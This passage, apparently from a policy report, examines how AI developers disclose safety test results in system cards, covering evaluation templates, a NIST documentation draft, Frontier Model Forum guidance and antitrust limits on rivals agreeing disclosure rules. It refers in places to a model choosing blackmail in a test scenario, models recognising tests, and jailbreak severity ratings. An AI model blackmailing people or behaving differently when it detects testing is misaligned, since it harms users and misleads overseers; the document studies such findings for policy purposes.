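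For each result, the software shows whether an outsider could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether other reports of the same score agree. Researchers can see each missing setting, while policymakers get a plain-language summary. Ghosh and colleagues give no grades and set no pass mark. They describe the system as permissive, meaning a partly completed card is still useful.

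By 2026 the collection held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases at least one setting needed to rerun the test was missing, most often the maximum length of the model's answers or the temperature, which controls how much those answers vary. For 180 combinations of a model and a benchmark, the collection had scores from both the developer and an outside tester. The developers' entries gave none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' gave 16.6% of them on average. Part of this gap may come from the software copying many results from leaderboards that may have dropped details the developer did publish. But the temperature is a single number that reveals very little, so a floor could require it with little burden on developers.

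The collection also shows how rarely anyone checks a developer's figures. Scores for 98.2% of the combinations came from only one party. When several organizations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the software's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Another tester might therefore get a different score from the one in a system card.

Government bodies have mostly preferred broader wording. In the OECD questionnaire for the Hiroshima code, companies describe their own practices, so they can probably answer in full without reporting a bad result for any particular model. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), calls on evaluators to state a test's purpose and document its methods, which is sound advice but hard to use as a checklist.

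In July, the American standards agency NIST released a draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), that may become an international standard. NIST intends to submit the final version to the American committee that contributes to ISO, the international standards organization. Use would be voluntary at every stage, but a company could claim to conform only if its document met the requirements.

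Those requirements are light. The basic model template has eight fields, including intended use, design, training and evaluation, but only the one that identifies the model is compulsory. A document giving a model's name and version could conform without any test results. A more detailed default version recommends evaluation results but doesn't require them, and it makes information about outside testing optional. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), commenting on an earlier outline, praised the flexible template and the exceptions for security and proprietary information.

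The default version is particularly weak on candor about risk. It recommends a risk analysis if people have already publicly documented harm from the model or a similar one. The recommendation does not cover a developer that privately discovers a new problem, although the public most needs to know about such findings. The same condition makes the analysis compulsory for datasets, and Amironesei and Dunietz do not explain the difference.

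The draft also covers only a model's architecture and parameters, leaving out the filters and other software around it. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) had already proposed this narrower scope, and methods for documenting whole systems are less mature, according to the 2026 draft. Under this definition, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are a single model, and the template leaves out the classifiers that distinguish them. The Center for Democracy & Technology objected that many of the most significant risks come from interactions between components, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. It pointed to several research frameworks for documenting systems and wanted NIST to commit to covering systems later.

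The most useful part of the draft for a disclosure floor is the profile, which anyone can write to adapt the template to a particular field or level of risk. A profile can make optional fields compulsory and add new ones, but it cannot remove a requirement. A group of frontier developers could therefore write one that makes test results and risk analysis compulsory and adds fields for safeguards and misaligned behavior. They would then have an agreed list in a format that other industries also use. NIST took comments until 16 September 2026 and has said the next revision may be final.

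### Deception and sabotage

Developers are penalized most for disclosing findings about how a model behaves, and the templates cover those findings least. The card for Claude Opus 4 included a long set of biology tests as well as the blackmail scenario, and the headlines were about blackmail. STREAM covers only the biology tests. None of the eight main fields in the NIST template is about deception or sabotage. Ghosh and colleagues' software can accept results from any benchmark, but a scenario a company invents for its own card is usually not a benchmark.

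McCaslin and colleagues had good reasons to start with chemical and biological weapons. National security experts have studied these weapons for decades, developers agree more about danger thresholds for them than in many other areas, and most system cards already include relevant benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be relatively easy to extend STREAM to cyberattacks or to models that improve themselves.

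Tests of deception are further from the original design. Evaluators in a biology test try to draw out the model's best performance because an attacker would do the same, but the harder a blackmail scenario pushes the model toward blackmail, the less the result shows about ordinary use. There is also no expert score to compare with, and the rate at which office workers commit blackmail would be a strange baseline. Still, most of STREAM's questions have a natural counterpart in deception tests, and the table below gives one possible adaptation.

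| STREAM item for a biology test | Counterpart for a blackmail test |
|---|---|
| A sample question and answer | The scenario, the instructions and the choices open to the model |
| The version tested and its safeguards | The same, including serious findings about versions that the company never released |
| Scores of human experts | Rates for earlier models and competitors' models in the same scenario |
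| Average or best score, with the number of runs | How often the behavior occurred, over how many runs and in which variations |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | The behavior or rate that would have delayed the release |
| Disagreements about interpretation | Advice from outside testers, including advice against release |
| None | How often the model appeared to recognize that it was in a test |

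Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 would have done fairly well on this list, since it already gave the scenario, the rate and the outside testers' advice. A template would have changed more for the other companies, particularly for any that had run similar tests and published nothing.

The last row is relevant to the Haiku 4.5 card, where Anthropic withheld its full blackmail results because of test awareness. If a company reported the share of runs in which the model remarked on the test, readers could judge how good that reason was. Attestation could also help. An outside body would receive the withheld results and confirm that they fit the company's description.

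The row about competitors' models would do the most to reduce the penalty, but no company can fill it in using only its own models. If several developers ran the same scenario before each release, every card could include the others' latest rates. The developers would need to agree on which tests to run, and STREAM contains no such agreement. Even when three companies use the same test, they can publish figures that readers can't compare, as happened with the virology scores.

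If developers competed on their STREAM scores, they would also have an incentive to leave out poorly documented tests, because scorers apply the criteria only to the tests that a card contains. If readers compared average scores, OpenAI could have raised its average by dropping its worst-documented test, a set of long-form questions. For alignment, the easiest way to get a perfect score would be to report a single harmless test in great detail. A disclosure floor that used such a template would also need a list of compulsory tests.

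### Minimal answers and immature methods

Critics of templates worry mainly that a company may fill in the boxes with as little as possible and then claim to be transparent, and that a fixed form may lock in methods that researchers still barely understand.

To prevent minimal answers, McCaslin and colleagues replaced vague questions, such as whether a card describes how the test was developed, with specific ones, such as whether it describes the question-writers' expertise and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. Even a short answer to a specific question can be informative. For example, readers learn something important from one sentence saying that nobody compared the automatic grader with human graders.

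But a developer can earn full credit for several criteria by explaining why it did not do something, such as check its automatic grader, try to get around the safeguards, or test under alternative conditions. If it has no expert scores, it can give a detailed reason for their absence and some other comparison. A card could therefore score perfectly on these items while describing rather thin testing. Some criteria also apply only where relevant, and McCaslin and colleagues concede that outsiders will often be unable to tell whether a company skipped one of them. So STREAM does not guarantee serious testing, though it makes the lack of it easier to see. I expect most safety teams would be uncomfortable publishing "we did not check" release after release.

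This objection applies much more strongly to the NIST draft. Because nearly every field is optional, a company can conform while leaving out unflattering information, and the label may then do harm by suggesting that a real standard exists.

A demanding template has the opposite problem, since developers may ignore it. McCaslin and colleagues found that many criteria take only a few sentences to address. Five of the 23 that can apply to a test need answering only once per card, which leaves up to 18 for each test. At two sentences each, that is about a page and a half per test, or some 15 pages for a card with ten tests. Anthropic's 2026 card already gives chemical and biological risk about that much space, so the length would not be unusual, although the staff time might be. The best precedent in machine learning is the reproducibility checklist that the NeurIPS conference introduced in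 2019 and other conferences have since adopted. Conferences can make such a checklist a condition of publishing a paper, as medical journals can with their rules for reporting clinical trials, but nobody has that power over a system card.

STREAM does not specify which tests to run or what score is dangerous, so a company that invents a better biology test can report it under the same 28 criteria. The worry about immature methods therefore applies less strongly to STREAM.

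The worry applies fully to a list of compulsory tests. If developers had agreed in April 2025 to report the virology test in the form OpenAI used, they would have committed to a measure that could no longer distinguish o3 from o1. A fixed blackmail scenario would become outdated even faster, since models may learn to recognize it. The list would need a version number and scheduled revisions, and developers would need to be free to add a better test alongside an outdated one. Keeping the old test makes results comparable but less and less informative, while changing it every few months makes cards hard to compare. Someone would have to decide when to switch, and would need enough standing with all the developers that they would follow.

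## What the Frontier Model Forum has agreed

The Frontier Model Forum could probably set a disclosure floor more easily than any other body. Its six members include the companies with the fullest system cards, and it has spent three years writing guidance on testing models for dangerous abilities. But almost none of that guidance is binding, and the one agreement its members are known to have signed is about informing each other, not the public.

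### Members, money and method

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023, five days after promising the White House that they would set up or join such a body. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul commitments. No other company appears to have joined since, and a Forum paper from May 2026 names the same six.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page describes a nonprofit funded by membership fees. It is a 501(c)(6), the legal form American trade associations use. Executive director Chris Meserole runs the Forum, and a board of representatives from the member companies oversees it. The page's 2024 version also promised a global advisory board of leaders from across the field, but the 2026 version does not mention it. The Forum focuses mainly on severe risks to public safety, particularly from biological, chemical and nuclear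 weapons and from cyberattacks.

To join the Frontier Model Forum, according to its *Membership* page in 2024, a company must be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale, publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing their risks, and show that its safety reviews can delay or stop a release. It must also support outside research and help fund the Forum for at least three years. The requirement to publish guidelines is the closest the Forum comes to a disclosure floor, but it covers a company's general policy, not the test results for any particular model. The page gives no procedure for removing a member that stops meeting the conditions.

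xAI, Mistral, Nvidia, IBM and all the Chinese developers are outside. The Forum's definition of a frontier model would not necessarily exclude them, since a model qualifies if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. xAI and the strongest Chinese developers may well pass that test. The safety conditions are probably a bigger obstacle for some of them, such as Z.ai, which has not published a safety framework. A floor that applied only to Forum members would therefore cover companies that mostly publish already and leave out several of the silent rivals that make candor expensive.

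The members do not always act together either. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, a declaration whose signatories agree to disclose the capabilities, limitations and risks of frontier models and to follow common technical standards. Two non-members, Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere, also signed, but Google and Meta did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. How anyone would enforce the declaration is still unclear.

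The Forum consults experts when it writes its papers. For its first paper on safety evaluations, it interviewed safety experts at the member companies and held workshops with them. On biology it also consults outside specialists, and it promises on its *AI-Bio Workstream* page to publish nothing on the subject until experts in the field have reviewed it, because a careless paper could help an attacker. Neither of the Forum's two papers that deal most directly with disclosure records a vote by the companies or a promise from them to follow the paper's advice.

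### What the papers oblige members to do

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports in September 2026. None was a template for system cards, and the Forum does not appear to have published one since. The table sorts the Forum's output by how much it requires of members.

| Output | Examples | What members must do |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Taxonomies of safety tests | Nothing |
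| Accounts of current practice | Technical reports on safety frameworks; a paper on biosafety thresholds | Nothing |
| Recommendations | Best practices for evaluations; reporting tiers for biology tests | Nothing |
| Common scale | Jailbreak ratings, version 1.0 | Nothing so far |
| Signed agreement | Information sharing, March 2025 | Use what others share only for listed safety purposes |
| Membership conditions | See above | Publish risk guidelines, review safety, pay fees |

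The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (December 2024) starts from the observation that evaluations differ substantially in methods, purpose and terminology. Its definitions are modest but useful, because companies cannot agree on which tests to report until they use the same names for them.

The technical reports are closer to the contents of a system card. As part of a series on safety frameworks, the Forum published one on capability assessments in April 2025 and one on third-party assessments that August. Another report in the series, *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), outlines the companies' current approaches but leaves open the problem of baselines, meaning what to compare a model with when judging how much risk it adds. The Forum thought that common practices across the industry might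 help to solve it. Google's choice to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models showed why baselines matter to readers of system cards.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) goes further and records an "emerging industry consensus" on when a model's biological abilities may call for more tests or stronger safeguards. More than a year later, Anthropic and OpenAI still graded biological risk on different scales, so consensus in a Forum paper does not necessarily change how members report.

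The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from July 2024, makes six recommendations. Five are about running tests. One of these, which the NIST draft of 2026 leaves out, is to test the whole system as well as the model inside it. The sixth is about disclosure. Publishing a test's questions and methods lets outsiders repeat it and judge whether it is valid. But the questions could help an attacker, or end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well without being more capable. The Forum suggests publishing some questions and keeping the rest hidden. The advice is sensible but leaves open how many questions to publish and whether a company should publish the score.

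### Who should see the details of a biology test

The Frontier Model Forum's most detailed work on disclosure is *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025. It sorts the details of a biology test into three groups by who should see them. The Forum wants to avoid both releasing information that directly helps someone cause harm and drawing attention to a possible misuse.

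Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model helps people with little training to find mistakes in a laboratory procedure. It recruits 100 volunteers, gives half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, and compares their results. Under the tiers, the details would go to these readers:

| Tier | Readers | Details of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question; the field, such as virology; the type of study; the volunteers' training; the model tested; a sample task, if it is safe to publish; how the company calculated the scores; the main results for both groups; weaknesses, such as the small sample |
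| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | The full account of who might misuse the model and how; the detailed design; the detailed interpretation; how testers enhanced the model's performance |
| 3 | The developer and the few others who need to act, sometimes including government agencies | Any specific weakness an attacker could exploit; training data; private datasets |

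If companies followed tier 1, their cards would be fairly informative. Readers would learn how the comparison group did, which a company might prefer to leave out, and what flaws the company saw in its own study.

However, the tiers can change with the result. If the model gives no dangerous help, some experts think the developer should publish more than usual so that outsiders can check the claim. If the model crosses a danger threshold, the developer may keep most of the potentially harmful details private and publish only something general, such as the overall level of risk. This makes sense in biology, where the details might help someone build a weapon, but a developer could also use the rule to hide an embarrassing result. Readers would still see the risk level if the company reported it honestly. For vulnerabilities, the Forum suggests sharing details more widely once the company has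 fixed the problem, or after a set time such as 12 months. A disclosure floor could include a similar delay.

One footnote shows how the Forum settles disagreements. Many experts wanted companies to tell the public how they had enhanced a model's performance for a test, because a low score means little if the testers barely tried. Others worried that this would help attackers. The Forum found too little consensus for tier 1, so it put the item in tier 2 and suggested that companies might publish something vaguer, such as how many hours the work took. This approach favors the more cautious side and would tend to keep a list of compulsory disclosures short.

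The tiers also make it possible to test whether Forum guidance changes what members publish. They came out on 18 March 2025, and over the next 15 weeks three of the Forum's founders published the cards that Reed and colleagues later scored. The Forum had recommended that reports on benchmarks include one example question, with any hazardous words blacked out. None of the three cards had one. The companies had little time to adjust, and they broke no promise, since the Forum called its recommendations "general rather than absolute". But a sample question is one of the easiest items on the list to include, and the companies' experts had presumably discussed it.

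No counterpart for cyberattacks or for deception appears in the Forum's publication list.

### What members tell each other

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds: vulnerabilities, such as ways of getting around a model's safeguards; threats, such as groups trying to break into a developer's systems; and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to act on its own.

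So far the exchange is a pilot among the six members. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a company that receives information may use it only for nine purposes, all related to safety or security, such as improving its safeguards or designing evaluations. The Forum set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. It reports that the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but the brief gives no examples or figures. The Forum hopes to include other frontier developers and is exploring exchanges with governments.

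Sharing information privately avoids most of the penalty for candor. A developer that tells five competitors about a weakness avoids headlines and may learn about their weaknesses in return. The agreement could also help with the problem that the blackmail episode exposed. If Anthropic had shared its scenario through the Forum, the other members could have run it on their own models, because the agreement permits them to use shared information to design evaluations. The scenario might not have qualified, though, since a tendency to blackmail is not exactly a capability or a vulnerability. The nine permitted purposes also don't include publishing another company's results, so the public comparison that spread the criticism across the industry in June 2025 would have needed separate permission.

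In the same brief, from May 2026, the Forum distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is voluntary and continuous, and it goes in several directions. For example, a developer that finds a new way around its safeguards might warn the other members. Incident reporting usually follows from a law or an order. If an attacker uses that weakness to cause serious damage, the developer may have to notify a government authority within a fixed time. Incident response means containing the damage and repairing the system, and the developer's own staff do most of it.

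A system card does not fit any of these categories. It is a public document that a developer publishes when it releases a model, whether or not anything has gone wrong. A company could therefore take part in all three activities without publishing anything about a new model.

### A common scale for jailbreaks

In November 2026 the Forum published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, for scoring the severity of jailbreaks of a model's cybersecurity safeguards. Developers and testing organizations already had their own rating systems. The Forum wants them all to use a single scale, similar to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System that the security industry uses for software flaws, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

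A jailbreak gets four scores from 0 to 3. Two measure severity, based on how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools allow and how many kinds of attack it works for. The other two measure likelihood, based on how easy it is to use and to find. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. The first score counts most and limits the effect of the others, so a jailbreak that is easy to find but gives an attacker nothing new is not rated critical.

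A scale like this would make one kind of adverse finding, jailbreaks, much easier to compare. Readers of OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, for example, could not judge whether its universal jailbreaks were worse than what testers had found in a competitor's model. With a common scale, each card could give the number of jailbreaks at each rating. The members have also shown that they can agree on how to measure their own failures, since every entry on the scale is a safeguard that failed.

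This is still limited evidence that developers could agree on a disclosure floor. The Forum is taking comments on the framework until 21 December and advises against relying on it in the meantime. Business Standard describes it as a tool for deciding which weaknesses to fix first, and it does not appear to oblige anyone to publish a rating. The baseline will also move as models and tools improve, so a score of 0 in 2028 may not mean what it did in 2026. A moving baseline makes sense for deciding what to fix, but it would make old and new system cards harder to compare.

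Anthropic had published an early draft of its own severity scale in July, after working on it with outside partners. Tom's Hardware found the Forum's framework strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write it. If Anthropic did, a company that wanted a common reporting template could likewise publish a draft and then take it to the other members.

### The case for guidance and the case against

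The Forum makes its case for flexible guidance most clearly in the brief on incidents. It argues that very broad reporting rules can produce so many reports that officials miss the serious ones. Short deadlines can force companies to report before they understand what happened. If sharing information with competitors could trigger a legal duty, companies would share less. The Forum adds that sharing loses its value when companies fear a regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. Here the industry's own body comes close to describing the penalty for candor. Evaluation science is also young, and the Forum expects to revise its biology tiers as models and research advance.

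These are mostly arguments against badly written rules. The Forum accepts that incident reporting has a place and wants precise definitions tied to specific thresholds. The points about volume and deadlines are weak arguments against a floor for system cards, since companies release only a few major models a year and choose the dates themselves. The Forum also warns that when organizations interpret vague criteria differently, their reports become inconsistent and hard to compare. Recommendations that are "general rather than absolute" lead to the same problem.

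The main objection to the Forum setting standards is that its members would be writing them for themselves. They fund the Forum and fill its board, and its description no longer mentions the advisory board that might have brought in other views. A standard that six competitors must agree on will probably require little that any of them dislikes. It could also disadvantage companies that had no say in it. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation, and warned of "moat digging". He was responding to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, not to the Forum's work, but the worry about large companies protecting their position applies to both.

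Defenders of the Forum can reply that its members have most of the expertise. Few outsiders have run as many of these tests, and nobody else can describe how a safety team works under a release deadline. Members also scored higher than the other signatories to the White House commitments in Wang and colleagues' study, though perhaps only because they signed early.

Three members, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now seem to want something stronger. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with other large developers on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would be modeled on FINRA, through which the American securities industry supervises its own brokers. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies had first wanted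 federal oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they were going ahead without it and hoped to launch the body by early 2027.

The new body's planned tasks are closer to a disclosure floor than anything the Forum has done. According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report, the body would set rules for how developers report safety incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The second task could cover the promise to publish reports on new models. The companies have not settled who may join. Meta, a Forum member since 2024, and many developers of open models were not expected to be among the first companies assessed. Some people in the industry fear that the body will shut open-model developers out of writing the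 standards. One person who had taken part in the Forum's work doubted that another organization would solve much, since companies and policymakers sometimes create one in response to public worry.

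## Whether competitors may lawfully agree on what to disclose

A standards body run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be a group of competitors agreeing on how each should behave. Antitrust law exists largely to stop rivals from making agreements that hurt their customers, and AI companies often cite it as a reason for not working together on safety. In the United States, an agreement to publish more about each new model is probably lawful if the companies write it carefully. An agreement to slow down or hold back models carries much more legal risk, and most of the antitrust dispute of 2026 has been about agreements of that kind.

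### How American courts judge agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the law only to unreasonable restraints. Section 1 also covers only agreements, so it doesn't apply if OpenAI lengthens its system cards just because customers prefer Anthropic's longer ones.

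Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal per se, so the plaintiff need not prove any harm and the companies cannot defend the agreement by explaining its benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, under which the plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can respond that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

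If four developers agree not to release any new model for six months, their customers get fewer products, and a court could call this a limit on output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a formal agreement to pause could be illegal per se for this reason. If the same four instead agree to publish, with every release, how often their models attempt blackmail in tests, customers get the same models on the same day and know more about them. A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason to that agreement, and a plaintiff would struggle at the first step, which is to show harm to competition.

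A disclosure rule can still affect output if the companies word it badly. A rule that "no member releases a model until its card is complete" commits them directly to delay, while a rule that "each member publishes a card on the day of release" does so only indirectly. A list of required tests that takes two months to run would also start to look like a waiting period.

The companies' reason for the floor also matters. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defense because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently, given the scale of the possible harm to outsiders, but doesn't count on it. Developers would not need the safety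 argument to defend a disclosure floor, because they could say that it helps competition by letting buyers compare products and choose better.

### Dentists, lumber and what customers may learn

The closest precedents concern trade associations that controlled what customers could find out. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), about three quarters of the dentists practicing in California belonged to an association whose ethics code barred misleading advertising. In practice the association also blocked many claims about discounts and quality. For example, a dentist could not advertise low prices without giving details of the discount. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, condemned the rules after a fairly brief analysis. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the case needed a closer look, because patients find dental work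 hard to judge and the rules might plausibly protect them from being misled. The majority cited the original economics paper on "lemons". When the case was sent back, an appeals court ruled for the dentists.

The case supports a disclosure floor because it shows that courts can accept a common rule about information in a market where buyers cannot easily judge quality, such as the market for AI models. It also helps that the rules in the case restricted advertising, whereas a floor only adds to what companies publish.

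Another group of dentists lost in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). They had agreed not to send X-rays to patients' insurers, which wanted them to check whether treatment was necessary. The dentists argued that insurers might misread the X-rays and refuse to pay for care that patients needed. The Supreme Court upheld the FTC's ruling against them because they had agreed to withhold something their customers wanted. A developer might argue that the public would misread a blackmail test, and it may be right, given the headlines of May 2025. But if several developers agreed to withhold the results for that reason, they would be making the same argument as the dentists.

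Companies writing a common standard also exchange information, and that exchange can break antitrust law even if the standard is harmless. In 1921 the Supreme Court ruled against hardwood producers who had sent each other detailed reports on sales, prices and stock while their association's analyst urged them not to overproduce. In 1925 it allowed flooring manufacturers to share average costs and figures for past sales, which also appeared in trade journals that buyers read. System cards are much closer to the flooring case, because they are public and describe models that are already out. Draft cards for unreleased models are closer to the hardwood case, since they would tell competitors what a company was about to sell and roughly when.

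This affects the proposal to put every developer's latest blackmail rate in every card. The companies could do so using figures that are already public. If they wanted to compare results before release, they could send them to an independent body that returned only what each company needed.

### Three possible agreements

The safest design is a recommended template that any company may ignore. Each company would stay free to decide what to publish, so a plaintiff would have trouble identifying a restraint. The remaining risks come from how the template is drafted. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring packed a standards association's annual meeting with new members to vote down a rival plastic product, and the Supreme Court refused to exempt them from antitrust liability. Developers of closed models could use a template to disadvantage open-weight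 rivals more subtly. If half of its safety fields concerned the monitoring of user accounts, every open-weight model would look deficient, because a developer cannot monitor people who run the model on their own computers.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) concluded that competing AI companies can work together lawfully, and even benefit consumers, if they have the right antitrust procedures. The obvious procedures for agreeing on a disclosure template are a written agenda, a lawyer in the room, a ban on discussing release dates and prices, and a public draft that smaller companies can comment on.

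A binding minimum enforced by expulsion is riskier but probably still lawful. Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, also prove that competitors made an agreement. The same is true of a disclosure agreement, but proof of an agreement is much less damaging when the agreement gives customers more information and doesn't restrict output.

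The harder issue is how expulsion affects the company. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a purchasing cooperative had expelled a member without a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the expulsion was not illegal per se unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that members needed to compete. Losing a seat at the Frontier Model Forum would probably not stop a developer from selling models, but losing a standards body's approval might, if banks or government agencies bought only from approved companies. Fair membership criteria, a hearing and a right of appeal would make a legal challenge less likely to succeed.

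The members should also avoid using their other businesses to punish a developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out much of the computing power that smaller AI companies use. If they agreed to refuse service to a developer with no system card, that would be a boycott, and a court could treat it far more harshly than the loss of a membership.

The third design, an agreement not to publish beyond the minimum, is the dangerous one. Developers may want it because they could stop worrying about looking less open than their rivals. Under it, Anthropic could have reported on alignment in general terms but not published its blackmail rate. The agreement would closely resemble the Indiana dentists' agreement, and the companies would have trouble naming any benefit to customers. A promise not to mention a rival's bad results in advertising would raise a similar problem, even though it would reduce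 the penalty for candor.

Details that would help someone build a weapon are a partial exception, because companies could defend a narrow agreement to withhold them much more easily than a general ceiling on disclosure. They may not need an agreement at all, since the Forum's reporting tiers for biology tests are recommendations and each member decides for itself.

### The limited protection for standards bodies

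Congress has reduced, but not removed, the antitrust risk of some joint work. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying research ventures under the rule of reason. For ventures that notify the government, it also limits damages to the plaintiff's actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead 2026) explains that the Act excludes agreements that restrict output.

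In 2004 Congress extended this protection to standards bodies. They had faced a serious risk of liability since 1982, when the Supreme Court held a nonprofit engineering society liable for what its volunteers did in its name. To qualify, a body must be open, balance the interests of those affected, follow fair procedures, hear appeals and work by consensus. The protection covers the body but not the companies that take part in it.

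The Frontier Model Forum probably does not qualify, since its members control it. A body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set up for themselves would have the same problem unless it gave customers, smaller developers and outside experts a real say. The committee to which NIST plans to send its documentation template is a better candidate. For developers, writing a stricter version of that template through such a committee would be somewhat safer than a private agreement, but slower.

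Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would likely challenge a proposed plan. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* objects that these letters often take months, which is too slow when researchers need to warn each other about a new weakness. That objection hardly applies to a disclosure floor, because the companies would agree on it once and could wait for an answer.

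Competitors currently have little general guidance. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies have since asked for public comments on possible new guidelines. Just Security notes that even favorable guidance would not stop private plaintiffs from suing, or bind courts hearing claims under state law.

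### The waiver and the lawsuit of 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow the development of frontier models until safety research catches up. He acknowledged the antitrust problem and wrote that the government need not join the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work.

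Both can be right, because they may have been talking about different activities. The first step in Amodei's plan was to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which any company can do alone. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. A company also does not need a waiver to publish a longer system card. Coordinating the speed of development involves more than one company, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that existing statutes protect it only in part.

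Six days later, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (now called SpaceXAI) and Google in federal court in Northern California. Their lawyers hope to represent subscribers nationwide. The plaintiffs claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow the progress of their products, giving subscribers less for their money. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that, according to the plaintiffs, the coordination took place largely on 12 September, when Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei.

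The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). They also cite a July statement by senior staff at several AI companies, who wrote that competitive pressure was too strong for any one company to slow down alone, as a sign that talks began months before the essay. But the statement asked governments to act, so it could equally well be an appeal by a group of employees rather than a sign of talks.

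The case is at an early stage. xAI tried to separate the claims against it and take them to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October. A judge has since refused to separate them (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 16 November 2026). No court appears to have decided whether the four companies agreed to anything, or whether public statements of support could amount to an agreement.

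This lawsuit is about pace. A subscriber who sued over a disclosure floor would have to explain how more information about Claude made it worth less, and could probably argue only that the cost of writing system cards raised prices. Still, the case may discourage work on disclosure because it gives company lawyers another reason to keep staff out of meetings with competitors. If it goes ahead, the plaintiffs' lawyers may also be able to demand private messages between the companies. Lawyers were already cautious before the suit. The Frontier Model Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to detect distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another company's outputs.

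In July, before Amodei's essay, four members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill that resembles his waiver. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would protect companies that share information or help each other with six kinds of serious AI risk, including weapons and the loss of human control. It would also protect coordinated delays if the companies notify the Justice Department first. The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to address those risks. A Just Security article supports the bill, and its writers worked on an earlier version of the proposal. The bill would do a lot for private warnings and pauses but probably little for a disclosure floor, because an agreement to publish adverse findings is neither a delay nor mainly a way for companies to inform each other.

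PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies suspect that an antitrust exemption would strengthen the largest developers. Developers who want a disclosure floor can avoid most of this opposition by not seeking an exemption.

### Meetings under the White House accord

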